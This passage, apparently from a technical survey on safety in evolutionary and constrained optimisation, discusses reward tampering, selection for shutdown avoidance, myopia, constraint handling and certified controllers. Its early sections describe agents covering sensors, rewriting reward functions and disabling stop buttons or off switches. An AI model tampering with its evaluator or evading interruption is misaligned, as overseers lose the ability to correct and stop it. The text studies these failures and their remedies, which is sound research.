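- The agent judges predicted futures by the reward function it has now, so it gains nothing by rewriting the function. One version also plans as if later changes to the function would not affect its later actions. It neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and it gathers diamonds as intended. A version that does take those effects into account avoids the user, keeps the faulty function and gathers rocks.
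- The agent treats the intended reward function as a fixed unknown and the user's feedback as evidence about it. Alternatively, it works out what the function would have become if the agent had followed some safe policy.
- Against false sensor readings, the reward can depend on the full record of actions and observations, or on the agent's own beliefs about the state of the world.

Most of these specifications require an agent that predicts outcomes and compares them before acting. A plain evolved controller turns sensor readings into motor commands without predicting outcomes, and the genetic algorithm that produced it has no model of the office either.

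A more serious difficulty is that the principles change the quantity that the agent maximises, while selection still uses the observed score. Suppose a mutation makes a controller drive close to the wall, where fluff covers its dirt sensor, and the evaluator records a clean floor. This controller scores 20 and the others score 10. Under roulette selection, the ratio of tampering controllers to the rest doubles each generation, even though none of them has a goal that involves the sensor. Starting from one in 100, and ignoring luck and further mutation, they are a majority after seven generations and more than 99% of the population after fourteen. Luck does matter at the start, since the first one has about a 14% chance of leaving no copies.

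The same could happen even if the candidates followed the principles. A firm might evolve the settings of planners that evaluate predicted futures with their current reward function. A mutant with a slightly faulty planner could accidentally run into the wall, cover its sensor and outscore its siblings, and selection would then spread the fault. The guarantee assumes a working planner, which selection on the observed score does not preserve.

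Lacking a goal also limits an evolutionary search. A capable planner could devise a twenty-step way of tampering and carry it out on the first attempt, whereas selection can only favour tampering that has already happened. If the twenty steps need twenty separate mutations and give no fitness advantage until the last, a population is unlikely to find them all. Short accidents like the covered sensor therefore seem the more realistic danger in a plain search.

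The diagrams remain useful because an engineer can replace the reward with the selection score and trace the paths from a candidate's behaviour to that score. If no path runs through the evaluator's code, tampering with that code cannot raise the candidate's score. The evaluator can also use versions of some of the remedies. It could score each run with a copy of the fitness function saved beforehand. It could also check the run's log and reject any candidate that touched the sensor, which amounts to a reward based on the full record. This check is easy to add because the evaluator already scores whole runs.

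But Everitt and colleagues note that a reward function cannot penalise an agent that has already replaced it, so both the saved copy and the log need protection from the candidates. They do not expect such isolation to work indefinitely as agents become more capable, so they change what the agent maximises. A search that selects on observed scores cannot do this.

### When interruption lowers the score

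The same reasoning applies to shutdown. Orseau and Armstrong, whose work Langlois and Everitt summarise, call an agent safely interruptible if it learns to act as if a supervisor's interruptions did not exist, and so does not learn to avoid them. This is a requirement on the learning rule, which Q-learning meets and ordinary Sarsa does not.

Suppose a cleaning robot earns 100 points for a full shift and nothing for a shift in which someone stops it. If people stop it in half of its shifts, it averages 50 points. A mutant that starts each shift by jamming its stop button loses 5 points' worth of cleaning time but averages 95, so it gets almost twice as many copies. If people stop the ordinary robot in only one shift out of 50, it averages 98 and the mutant does worse. With these numbers, selection favours jamming the button when people would otherwise stop the robot in more than one shift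 in 20.

Langlois and Everitt tested a version of this in a grid world. The agent's route to its goal passes through a cell where a supervisor permanently stops it half the time, unless it first goes to press a button that disables the off switch. In every run they analysed, the evolution strategy learned to head for the button and Q-learning did not.

Reinforcement learners can also learn to disable the switch, as one of their two versions of Sarsa did. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) likewise describes a reinforcement learner that finds by trial and error that it gets more reward if it leaves a rewarding spot, disables its stop button and comes back. The outcome depends on whether the algorithm counts the interruption against the policy.

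It can be useful for an agent to take changes to its actions into account. In another environment, a bottle of whisky lies on the agent's path. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards a random action replaces the agent's choice 90% of the time. The evolution strategy avoided the whisky. Q-learning drank it, damaging itself, because it ignores changes to its actions, which is also why it left the off switch alone.

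A designer can try to keep interruptions from lowering fitness. The simplest way is to discard interrupted runs and repeat them, so that the ordinary robot scores 100 and the mutant 95. But if people mostly stop the robot when it heads for the stairs, this also discards the evidence against controllers that head for the stairs.

*Enter the Matrix* proposes another fix. After someone presses the button, the agent's internal state still places it in the rewarding spot, although it is actually moving away. An evaluator could similarly finish an interrupted run in simulation and use the simulated score, if the simulation includes the stairs. Neither method stops button-jamming from spreading by drift if jamming doesn't lower fitness.

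### If the candidates are policies

However, in many searches the candidates are policies that act in an environment, and a specification for policies does not depend on how a policy was produced. "At most one collision per 100 episodes" applies to each candidate unchanged, and so does a filter on its actions. On this view, evolution is one more way of producing policies, and the answer to Lehman's question for most of robotics is that the existing specifications carry over.

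Safety-Oriented Search, a method by Marchesini and colleagues, uses a cost function from reinforcement learning in an evolutionary step. A reinforcement learner trains on the task reward as usual, while the method stores the unsafe states that the learner visits. Periodically, the method copies the learner's network several times and mutates the copies.

To set the size of each mutation, the method measures how strongly the network's outputs in the unsafe states respond to each weight, and divides random Gaussian noise by this sensitivity. Noise of 0.1 changes a weight with sensitivity 2 by 0.05, and a weight with sensitivity 0.5 by 0.2. A floor on the sensitivity prevents very large changes to weights that barely affect these outputs.

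The method then runs each copy and discards any that earns less reward or incurs more cost than the original. It compares the original with the remaining copies and picks the network that least often breaks three handwritten rules, such as a requirement to turn or back away when hazards are too close in front. That network replaces the learner, and ordinary training resumes. The method estimates violations from samples because formally checking the rules would have lengthened training on one task from a couple of hours to more than 48. With 60 samples, the error was below 0.5%.

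Marchesini and colleagues tested the method on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots have to avoid hazards, with ten runs per algorithm. They combined it with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. The combination earned about as much reward as PPO alone, and its final cost was close to that of the constrained algorithm that stayed within its limit most reliably, which often learned to avoid collisions by standing still or driving in circles. The evolutionary step added about 4% to training time. When the researchers used plain Gaussian noise instead, or measured sensitivity in arbitrary states, the combination had lower reward and higher cost than PPO alone.

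The cost function and the mutations work well together, but the constraint did not carry over. The method has no cost limit d and requires only that a replacement have a cost no higher than the current network's. For the comparison, the researchers set the constrained algorithms' limit to the cost their own method had reached. They call their mutations safe, but the formula uses only the size of each sensitivity, so it keeps behaviour in unsafe states similar without steering it towards safer actions, which selection has to find. The method also assumes access to a simulator.

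### Myopic learners in a selected population

The reply works less well for specifications about how a system learns. One such proposal is to make a learner myopic, so that it maximises only its immediate reward. A myopic news recommender has no incentive to change readers' tastes today to make their clicks easier to predict tomorrow. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested what happens when an evolutionary process selects among myopic learners.

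In one test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next by one point. Constant cooperation earns 0 per step and constant defection earns −½, but a myopic learner should defect because it ignores the next step. Learners trained on their own almost always defected.

The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. In large populations the learners often cooperated, although each one's own learning rule was still fully myopic. This is partly because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it is receiving the benefit of that earlier cooperation when selection compares scores and copies the best learners.

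Cooperation is harmless in this game, but it represents any behaviour that changes the world now to get more reward later. In a toy news recommender, population-based training made predictions more accurate and also made users' interests change faster and further.

Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by rotating the learners among copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one learner's cooperation goes to another. In the simple tests, this reduced cooperation to nearly its original level, although it still reached 20% in some small populations. Rotation did not work well in the recommender. A designer could therefore make every learner myopic and still get a population that behaves non-myopically.

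### Candidate, search or neither

Cost limits, action filters and penalties for side effects carry over to a candidate solution as long as it takes actions. A credit-scoring formula only informs the actions of the bank that uses it, so to apply a cost limit, the designer would have to treat the formula and the bank's lending rule together as the policy and count harm to borrowers as a cost. Relatedly, Lehman warns that accuracy on old records is only a proxy for good lending.

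A limit on total damage applies to the whole search. So does the requirement that candidates should not score higher by tampering or avoiding interruption. Both requirements concern the evaluator and the selection rule, so an engineer can check them even if no candidate has goals.

Safe interruptibility does not carry over in its original form to a fixed controller or to the search that produces it. It describes how a learning rule treats interruptions, but a fixed controller has no learning rule, and selection on total reward treats interruptions wrongly. A plain search also has no counterpart to agents that judge the future by their current reward function or by their own beliefs. If the candidates learn or plan, these specifications can apply to them, but selection may undo the specified behaviour, as it did with myopia.

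This partly answers Lehman's question. Selecting on one score for the whole run seems to matter more than lacking a gradient. Anything that raises the score counts in a candidate's favour, including tampering and evading a supervisor, and evolution strategies learned to disable the off switch even though they estimate a gradient. The other half of his question concerns searches without an explicit objective, which may have no such score to protect.

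## Safety as a property of the solution returned

A search may try thousands of controllers, but the firm installs only the one it returns. If the firm can state its safety requirements as limits on that controller, the search becomes a constrained optimisation problem:

maximise f(x) subject to gⱼ(x) ≤ 0 for j = 1, …, m

Here f(x) is the candidate's score on the task, and each gⱼ(x) measures how far the candidate exceeds some limit. If the robot must never press on anything with more than 50 newtons, g(x) is the largest force in its test run minus 50. A candidate that meets every constraint is feasible. A candidate's violation is the sum of its excesses, Σ max(0, gⱼ(x)), which is zero if the candidate is feasible.

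Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2022) point out in *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?* that a search may break a feasibility constraint any number of times without serious consequences. The difficulty is ending the search with a candidate that meets the constraints and does the task well. Constraints whose violation does damage during the search need different treatment.

### Ranking a violator against a safe candidate

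Suppose controller A scores 10 with a violation of 0.5, and controller B scores 8 with no violation. A cleans more of the floor but presses too hard on the furniture.

The simplest method, known as the death penalty, discards every infeasible candidate and uses no information from them. Rahimi, Gandomi and colleagues (2022) write in *A Review on Constraint Handling Techniques for Population-based Algorithms* that it also uses many evaluations and often fails. If the first population contains no feasible candidate, the method has nothing to select.

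A penalty function instead multiplies the violation by a weight r and subtracts the result from the score. With r = 2, A gets 10 − 2 × 0.5 = 9 and beats B. With r = 5, A gets 7.5 and loses. The two tie at r = 4, which is A's advantage in score divided by its violation. A third controller that also scores 10 but has a violation of only 0.05 beats B at any weight below 40. A weight high enough to rule out solutions with large violations can therefore still rank one with a small violation above a solution with none.

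Very large weights cause a different problem by making the search settle early on a poor design. Deb (1998), in *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms*, tried several weights on a standard engineering problem, designing a cheap welded beam that satisfies five constraints. He ran a genetic algorithm 50 times for each weight, with 40,080 evaluations per run. Thirteen of the runs with a weight of 1 never found a feasible design. At larger weights all 50 runs found one, but most ended with a design that cost over 50% more than the best known. The first feasible design had such an advantage over the infeasible ones that its copies took over the population before the search found anything better.

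Deb's own method compares candidates two at a time by three rules:

- A feasible candidate beats an infeasible one.
- Of two feasible candidates, the one with the better score wins.
- Of two infeasible candidates, the one with the smaller violation wins.

B beats A under these rules, and no choice of weight can change that, because a better score never makes up for a larger violation. A smaller violation of one constraint can still make up for a larger violation of another, because Deb scales each constraint, for example by dividing a stress by its limit, and then adds the violations together. A robot that is 10% over its noise limit then counts as just as bad as one that is 10% over its force limit. For safety constraints, the designer should probably choose the scales according to how much harm exceeding each limit does.

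Other methods are less strict, at least for part of the search:

- Stochastic ranking, which Runarsson and Yao devised, sorts the population through comparisons that are partly random. When a pair includes an infeasible candidate, the method compares scores with probability P_f and violations otherwise. At P_f = 0.4, A would win 40% of its direct comparisons with B. According to *Adaptation and Self-Organization in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2009), this avoids the scaling problems of penalty functions, because P_f directly controls how much infeasibility changes the ranking.
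- The ε-constraint method treats a violation of up to ε as if it were zero. A beats B while ε is at least 0.5 and loses once ε is smaller. *RDEx-CSOP* (2026) describes a version that shrinks ε during the search. With 100 candidates in its elite group, ε starts at the 80th smallest violation in the group, falls to the 20th smallest halfway through, and is zero for the last fifth of the evaluation budget.
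- Repair changes an infeasible candidate until it is feasible. If the speed limit is 0.5 metres per second and a candidate's speed setting is 0.7, the algorithm can reset it to 0.5. Repairing A is harder if its excessive force comes from hundreds of network weights acting together.
- A search can also treat low violation as an extra objective. One candidate then dominates another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so both can survive, and somebody has to pick a feasible candidate at the end. Coello Coello and Mezura Montes, in *Constraint-handling in genetic algorithms through the use of dominance-based tournament selection*, used dominance to handle constraints without a penalty function.

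These methods are old but still in use. *Decoupling Constraints from Two Directions for Evolutionary Constrained Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) notes that they remain effective when constraints have a fairly simple structure, and that most newer algorithms incorporate them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Assisted Component Auto-Configuration of Differential Evolution Algorithm for Constrained Optimization* (2025) includes several of them, such as the death penalty and feasibility rules, in a pool of components for an automatically configured algorithm.

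### Why violators stay in the population

Keeping a dangerous controller in the population can be useful even when a safe one is available, because the dangerous one may be a single mutation away from a better safe one.

Suppose A differs from B only in driving faster, and a controller that drives faster and also brakes earlier scores 9.5 with no violation, while one that only brakes earlier scores 7. If each of the two mutations has a 1% chance of appearing in a given offspring, a search that discards A must either get both at once, which happens in one offspring in 10,000, or keep the controller that scores 7 even though it is worse than B. A search that keeps A needs only the earlier braking, which appears in 1 in 100 of A's offspring.

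The best feasible candidate often lies exactly at a limit, such as the highest speed at which the robot can still stop in time. Rahimi and colleagues write that a population should keep some infeasible candidates so that it can converge on such a limit. Candidates just beyond the limit help to locate it from the infeasible side.

*REFINE* (2026) makes a related criticism of feasibility-first ranking, in the context of evolving written strategies for sorting security alerts. The constraint is a recall of 1.0, meaning that the strategy misses no real threat. A strategy with a recall of 0.875 may need only one more rule, but small edits change recall in jumps, so there is no smooth path to 1.0. *REFINE* objects that feasibility-first ranking treats this strategy as no better than one with a recall of 0.75. That is true of the death penalty but not of Deb's rules, which prefer the strategy with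 the smaller violation. Even under Deb's rules, however, the almost feasible strategy loses to every feasible one, including nearly useless ones, so it may still disappear.

If violators stay in the population, the fittest candidate at the end may be one of them. At a penalty weight of 2, a program that picks the fittest candidate would return A. The engineer should store the best feasible candidate separately, and the search should return nothing if it never finds one. With an evolution strategy, the engineer also has to test the central vector θ itself.

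### Which safety requirements can be constraints

*A Taxonomy of Constraints in Simulation-Based Optimization* (Le Digabel and Wild, 2015) classifies constraints by whether they are quantifiable, relaxable, a priori and known. A constraint is quantifiable if someone can measure how far a candidate meets or breaks it. It is relaxable if the simulator still gives meaningful results when a candidate breaks it. It is a priori if someone can check it without running a simulation, and known if the problem description states it.

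| Requirement | Quantifiable? | Relaxable? | Checked how? | Known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The speed setting is at most 0.5 metres per second | Yes | Yes | Beforehand | Yes |
| The time between two motor commands is above zero, or the simulator cannot run | Yes | No | Beforehand | Yes |
| Contact force stays below 50 newtons | Yes | Yes | In simulation | Yes |
| The robot touches nobody, and the simulator reports only yes or no | No | Yes | In simulation | Yes |
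| The simulator must not crash, as it does for some controllers without explanation | No | No | In simulation | No |

The four questions, each with two answers, give nine classes rather than sixteen because every hidden constraint has the same answers, shown in the last row.

According to Le Digabel and Wild, only the proposed solution has to meet a relaxable constraint, while every candidate has to meet an unrelaxable one. Most safety requirements on a simulated robot are relaxable, since the simulator can calculate a collision with a person as easily as a clean stop. But the definition depends on whether a run gives valid information, not on whether it causes harm. A real robot that injures someone still produces a valid score for its run, so the constraint against injury would count as relaxable even though breaking it is unacceptable.

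A yes-or-no constraint gives selection little guidance. If every controller in the population touches someone, they all tie under Deb's third rule. The engineer can often turn the answer into a number, such as the count of contacts in 100 runs or the robot's smallest distance from a person. Some measurements work on only one side of the limit. Le Digabel and Wild give the example of a program that has to finish within ten seconds. If the engineer stops any run that reaches ten seconds, they know how much time a successful run had left but not how long a failed run would have taken. A force sensor that reads no higher than 50 newtons has the same defect.

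Hidden constraints are harder to handle. *Towards a Systematic Development Process of Optimization Methods* (2016) calls them the worst kind because they essentially mean working with faulty software. Le Digabel and Wild disagree that the software must be faulty. If a simulator takes the logarithm of x and the search has no constraint keeping x positive, the simulator fails for negative values even though it has no bug.

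When the simulator leaves something out, like the vase in the earlier example, the run finishes normally, with no crash to show that something is wrong. None of the methods above can enforce a requirement that nobody wrote down and nothing measures.

### Conditions that vary

The office will not look the same every day, so a controller's violation depends on the conditions as well as on the controller. Write ξ for one set of conditions, such as where the furniture stands, where people walk and how noisy the sensors are. A robust constraint requires

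g(x, ξ) ≤ 0 for every possible ξ

whereas a chance constraint allows a small probability of failure ε:

P(g(x, ξ) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε

A controller that hits someone in one room layout out of 1,000 violates the robust constraint but satisfies the chance constraint with ε = 1%. But the chance constraint counts all failures equally, so a designer who can accept some scratched table legs but hardly any injuries needs a separate constraint, with its own ε, for each kind of failure.

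The robust form is the natural one for safety, but it is usually unattainable. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, note that for general nonlinear systems with continuous uncertainty, no algorithm can always decide whether there is a controller that meets every constraint in every scenario. They therefore use a chance constraint instead. Because they estimate the probability of meeting the constraints from samples, they can establish that the chance constraint holds only with a stated confidence 1 − δ.

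Both forms cover only the conditions that the designer includes.

### Testing a candidate that tests have selected

One way to check a chance constraint is to run the controller in many randomly drawn rooms. The controller in the earlier example, which injures somebody once in 100 runs, would pass 100 independent tests without an injury with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. If a search produces 1,000 such controllers and tests each one 100 times, about 366 will pass. The tests are better at catching controllers that fail more often, since only about 6 out of 1,000 that fail 5% of the time would pass. But a perfect record in these tests cannot certify that the controller the search returns fails less than 1% of the time.

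Selecting by score can make this worse. Suppose the search also produces 1,000 controllers that never fail but score lower than the risky ones because avoiding failure makes them slower. All the safe controllers pass and most of the risky ones do not, but the highest scorer among those that pass is one of the 366 risky ones.

The winner therefore needs fresh tests that played no part in choosing it. A single controller that fails 1% of the time has less than a 1% chance of passing 459 such tests, because 0.99⁴⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0099. This calculation holds only if the engineer is willing to reject the controller. If it fails and the engineer tries the next one, the fresh tests become part of the selection. On average, between three and four of the 366 risky controllers would pass all 459 tests.

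One remedy is to set the number of tests in advance according to how many candidates will be tried. If each of 1,000 candidates must pass 1,146 tests, the chance that any candidate with a 1% failure rate passes them all is below 1%. This is only about two and a half times as many tests per candidate as a single candidate would need for the same limit, because each extra test multiplies the chance that such a candidate passes by 0.99.

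This remedy doesn't work if the search uses the same tests in every generation. If the evaluator always uses the same 100 rooms, mutations that happen to help in those rooms spread, and after enough generations a controller may turn left at the right moment in each room without being able to detect a wall. It would pass all 100 tests, but they are no longer a random sample of the conditions it will meet.

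### Sending counterexamples back to the search

SMC-ES, the algorithm that Curcio, Mancini and Tronci propose, alternates between searching for a control policy and checking it. An evolution strategy searches for a policy that meets the constraints in a finite set of scenarios, each of which fixes the starting state and the disturbances during the run. The algorithm then checks the policy by statistical model checking, which means running it on random scenarios to bound the probability that it breaks its specification. If the policy fails in any of these scenarios, the algorithm adds them to the set and resumes the search. The failed scenarios can be used to improve the policy as long as the next check uses new ones. The algorithm returns the policy once a check finds no failures, or returns nothing if the computing budget runs out first.

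With ε and δ both at 1%, a policy has to succeed in well over 1,000 consecutive random scenarios. The proof of the guarantee covers a single check, and repeated checks give a bad policy more chances to pass. But a policy that fails 1% of the time has about a 0.004% chance of passing 1,000 scenarios, so ten checks would raise its chance of passing to only about 0.04%.

Curcio and his co-authors applied the same check, for safety alone, to 25 ready-made policies for simulated walking robots, most of them trained by reinforcement learning. Only six passed. A policy that falls once in 1,000 scenarios would fail the check at least 63% of the time, so failing does not show that a policy falls often. A policy that passes can still fall. The certificate for the researchers' own policy only limits the probability of failure to 1%, although they write that the policy guarantees that a simulated humanoid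 never falls.

*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) added a curriculum. The algorithm first verifies a policy for a small region of starting states, then enlarges the region, trains again and verifies again. If it cannot find a policy for the larger region, it goes back to the last verified one.

The final regions were 6.14 times as large as the mathematically certified starting region for a cart that balances a pole, and 224.04 times as large for a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. The cart's state has four dimensions and the quadrotor's has twelve. If these are ratios of volume, both regions grew by a similar factor per dimension, about 1.57 on average.

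### Micro neural policies

*Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (Cao, Curcio and colleagues, October 2026) applied this method to networks small enough for a microcontroller. Engineers often train a large network and then compress it, but compression changes the network's actions, so any certificate for the original no longer applies. Cao and colleagues therefore searched directly for small networks, with two hidden layers of 2 to 32 neurons each. The networks controlled either the cart or the quadrotor 50 or 100 times a second.

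The constraints limit quantities such as position, speed and tilt. For example, the cart has to stay within 0.35 metres of the centre, and its pole within 0.8 radians of upright. For each combination of task, control frequency and network size, the method works as follows:

1. It derives a starting region from an approximate linear model of the machine and picks a representative set of scenarios from it.
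2. It runs the current policy on all of these scenarios and keeps those with the worst combinations of reward and violation.
3. It makes an evolution-strategy update to the policy's parameters θ, using pairs of opposite perturbations and running the perturbed policies only on the worst scenarios.
4. Once θ meets every constraint in the whole set, it tests θ on newly drawn scenarios. Any failures join the set, and the search resumes.
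5. When θ passes, it enlarges the region and repeats the process until no further enlargement succeeds.

The fitness in step 3 is an augmented Lagrangian, a penalty function whose weights the algorithm adjusts during the search. For a single constraint with violation C, it is

h = J − (λC + ½μC²)

where J is the reward and λ and μ are the weights. If λ = 2 and μ = 12, controller A from the earlier example gets 10 − (1 + 1.5) = 7.5 and loses to B. The algorithm adjusts the weights according to the population's average reward and violations, so the engineer doesn't have to find the right values by trial and error.

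The final certificate gives at least 99% confidence that, in a scenario drawn from the final region, the policy has at most a 1% chance of breaking a constraint or falling below its guaranteed reward. The researchers compared the method with a reinforcement learner that penalises constraint violations. They trained each method in two forms, with the network alone and with its output added to that of a fixed linear controller. The table shows how many of the five network sizes passed verification.

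| Task and frequency | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning + fixed controller | Evolution strategy | Evolution strategy + fixed controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart, 50 Hz | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Cart, 100 Hz | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Quadrotor, 50 Hz | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Quadrotor, 100 Hz | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |

The evolution strategy alone failed only with the smallest networks on the quadrotor. The reinforcement learners did much worse on an easier test, which checked only safety and only in the starting region. But they had only about three hours on one processor core, while the evolution strategy used up to 1,000 cores and took one to four hours on the cart and sometimes more than ten on the quadrotor. The evolution strategy also trained on its own counterexamples, whereas the reinforcement learners trained on randomly varied simulations. The results therefore support combining search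 with verification, but do not show how much the evolution strategy contributed.

The policies take up 0.5 to 7.5 kilobytes of memory, and each decision takes at most 259 microseconds on the microcontroller. Cao and colleagues also ran the best verified policy of each kind on physical machines. The evolution strategy's plain policies balanced the pole and flew the quadrotor through a series of waypoints.

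The version with the fixed controller had passed every check in simulation and had flown better than the plain policy in the manufacturer's more detailed simulator, but it crashed the real quadrotor at both frequencies. Cao and colleagues attribute the crashes to the fixed controller, which relies on an approximate model and did not adapt to the real machine. The search had added random noise to the sensors and motors, but noise that averages zero does not represent a model that is wrong in a consistent direction.

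The certificate covers only scenarios drawn from the simulator, so the crashes do not contradict it. Certifying the physical quadrotor to the same standard would take at least 459 flights without a failure, each from randomly drawn conditions. Cao and colleagues considered it impractical to reset the machines for every possible scenario, so they concentrated on a few difficult ones.

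## Safety as a limit on what may be tried during the search

The certified controllers for the cart and the quadrotor were found by searching in simulation, where a failed candidate could not damage anything. If a firm evolves a cleaning robot's controller in a real office, every candidate it tests can break something or hurt someone, even if the final controller is harmless. Kim and colleagues call a constraint a safety constraint if violating it causes an irrevocable loss, such as a broken machine or an injured patient. An unsafe evaluation is one that violates a safety constraint.

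### A budget for accidents

A safe optimisation problem has an objective f(x) and a safety function s(x), which measures how dangerous candidate x is. If low values are safe, the task is to

maximise f(x), with s(x) ≤ h for every candidate x that the search evaluates

where h is the safety threshold. This looks like the constrained problem of the previous section, but there the limit applied only to the returned solution. The designer knows h but has no formula for s, so the only sure way to find s(x) is to evaluate x.

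Kim and colleagues' definition also includes safe seeds and a safety budget. The seeds are candidates already known to be safe, such as the settings a robot uses today. The safety budget is the number of unsafe evaluations the designer will accept. The run ends when it uses up either this budget or the total number of evaluations allowed.

The right budget depends on how serious an accident would be. Kim and colleagues describe a search for patterns of electrical stimulation to help rats with spinal cord injuries. A bad pattern could set back an animal's recovery, so the budget was zero. Someone tuning a robot could keep several identical robots in reserve, and *CMA-ES for Safe Optimization* (Uchida, Hamano and colleagues, 2024) suggests using the number of robots as the budget.

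Feasibility constraints have no such budget, and a candidate can be feasible but unsafe, or safe but infeasible. For example, a controller too slow to finish the office overnight is safe but infeasible. Safety constraints also change what makes an algorithm good, since a designer may prefer one that finds a slightly worse controller but causes fewer accidents during the search.

### Small risks over many evaluations

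Suppose each candidate has a 0.1% chance of causing an accident, independently of the others. A search with a population of 100 over 100 generations evaluates 10,000 candidates, so it will cause 10 accidents on average. The chance that it causes none is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00005. This is true even if the solution it returns is harmless.

To have a 99% chance of no accident in 10,000 evaluations, the firm would need to reduce the risk of an accident in each one to about one in a million. The certificates in the previous section allowed a controller to fail 1% of the time. That may be acceptable for some machines, but 10,000 candidates that each failed at that rate would cause about 100 accidents.

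A search can do better than this by using the results of earlier evaluations to avoid dangerous candidates, but it then has to assume something about how untested candidates resemble tested ones. Allmendinger and Knowles pointed out in *Evolutionary Search in Lethal Environments* (2011) that if any unseen design could be lethal, a rule that allowed only safe evaluations would make innovation impossible.

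### When an accident removes a robot

Allmendinger and Knowles therefore accepted some losses and studied how to limit them. Their example is a small robotic capsule that a patient will eventually swallow. Engineers have a fixed number of prototypes and send new control software to each by radio. If the software destroys a capsule, the engineers cannot replace it, and every later generation has one fewer candidate.

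They simulated this with candidates of 50 bits on artificial fitness landscapes. Each run drew 1,000 random candidates, started from the best 30, and treated any candidate worse than the 250th best as lethal, so about three quarters of random candidates would have destroyed their robot. The runs lasted up to 200 generations. The table gives the average best fitness over 100 runs on a rugged landscape where a few bits matter much more than others.

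| Search method | No candidate is lethal | Bad candidates are lethal |
|---|---|---|
| Independent hill climbers, each flipping exactly one bit | 0.7434 | 0.6651 |
| Genetic algorithm, tournaments of two, each bit flips with probability 1/50 | 0.7305 | 0.6821 |
| Genetic algorithm, tournaments of four, exactly one bit flips | 0.7275 | 0.7072 |
| Genetic algorithm that breeds only from the best candidate, exactly one bit flips | 0.7207 | 0.7102 |

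The ranking of the algorithms reverses completely when some candidates are lethal. The hill climbers explore many regions independently, which makes them the best performers when mistakes are harmless. This independence probably hurts them when mistakes are lethal, because weak candidates near the threshold go on producing offspring. On landscapes like this one, the genetic algorithm in the second row typically lost its whole population after about 25 generations.

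The way bits flip matters even when the average number of flips is the same. If each of 50 bits flips with probability 1/50, one bit flips on average, but two or more flip about 26% of the time. These larger changes are more likely to produce a lethal solution. Adding crossover to half of the matings in the third row's algorithm also lowered its fitness in the lethal setting, from 0.7072 to 0.6936.

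With a fixed total of 6,000 evaluations, starting with many robots and running few generations worked better than the opposite. Allmendinger and Knowles conclude that engineers should spend more on building robots at the start and less on prolonging the tests.

This makes sense for capsules but not for injuries to people, because an accident counts in their model only if it leaves fewer robots to search with. They also trained a version of the algorithm to change its own settings during a run, and one policy that worked well increased the randomness only near the end, if enough robots were left. Losing robots at that stage does little harm to the search, but a person near one of them would be in more danger in the last generations than in earlier ones.

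### Staying away from past accidents

These algorithms remove lethal candidates from the population but do not try to recognise them before testing. An earlier method, which came from work on engines, did try. Kaji (2008), in *Automotive Engine Calibration with Experiment-Based Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization*, connected an evolutionary algorithm to a real engine on a test bench to tune the engine's control settings for goals such as low emissions, low fuel consumption and high torque. This avoided having to build and check a model of the engine, but every candidate ran on real hardware.

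*Avoidance of constraint violation for experiment-based evolutionary multi-objective optimization* (Kaji, Ikeda and Kita, 2009) addresses "extreme trials" that can break an engine or the measuring instruments. Its method, violation avoidance, works with any evolutionary algorithm. Before testing a new candidate, the algorithm finds the nearest candidate already tested. If that candidate was unsafe, it discards the new one and generates another.

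Suppose a robot was safe at a speed of 0.4 metres per second and unsafe at 1.0. The dividing line is halfway between them, at 0.7, so the algorithm will test 0.6 but not 0.8. If the robot becomes dangerous above 0.5, the test at 0.6 causes an accident, and the line moves down to 0.5. A designer can make the rule more cautious by doubling the measured distances to safe candidates, which would have put the first line at 0.6.

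If all the seeds are safe, the nearest tested candidate is always safe until the first accident, so violation avoidance rejects nothing before then. It therefore gives no protection if the budget is zero.

### How fast danger can rise

SafeOpt, which machine-learning researchers introduced in 2015, can rule out candidates before anything has gone wrong. It assumes a limit on how quickly the safety function changes. The function has a Lipschitz constant L if its value never changes by more than L per unit of distance between two candidates. For a tested candidate x and an untested one x′, this means

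s(x′) ≤ s(x) + L · distance(x, x′)

so x′ must be safe if its distance from x is at most (h − s(x))/L. This is the safe radius of x.

If the threshold is 5, the measured value is 2 and L is 1.5, the safe radius is (5 − 2)/1.5 = 2. Suppose the search then tests a candidate at a distance of 2 and measures 3.5. That candidate has a safe radius of 1, so the safe region now reaches a distance of 3 in that direction. The search can extend the region step by step without testing an unsafe candidate.

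This guarantee depends on L. If someone estimates L at 1 when it is really 1.5, the radius is 3, and the true value within that distance can reach 2 + 1.5 × 3 = 6.5, over the threshold of 5. An estimate of 3 is safe, but it shrinks the radius to 1 and slows the search.

Measurements also contain noise, so SafeOpt fits a Gaussian process to them, a statistical model that predicts a value for every candidate and gives a range of uncertainty around it. SafeOpt uses the least safe value in that range in place of s(x). If the range in the example reaches 2.3, the radius falls from 2 to 1.8. Within the safe region, SafeOpt tests the candidate with the widest range among those that might be the best or might enlarge the region. A simpler variant, Safe-UCB, tests the candidate whose score could be highest.

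Modified versions of both drop the Lipschitz constant, which designers rarely know, and accept a candidate if its whole predicted range is on the safe side of the threshold. Kim and colleagues set the range at two standard deviations, so a candidate whose range just reaches the threshold has about a 2.3% chance of being unsafe if the model is correct. As they note, a fixed range limits the risk of each evaluation, not of the whole run. If a search made 100 independent tests of such candidates, it would have about a 90% chance of at least one accident.

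### Six algorithms on two landscapes

Kim and colleagues compared these four Gaussian-process methods with an evolutionary algorithm that used violation avoidance and one that ignored safety. Each algorithm had 100 evaluations, started from 2 or 10 safe seeds, and ran 20 times on each problem. In both test problems, each candidate was a pair of numbers between −5 and 5 and counted as unsafe if its score was below a threshold.

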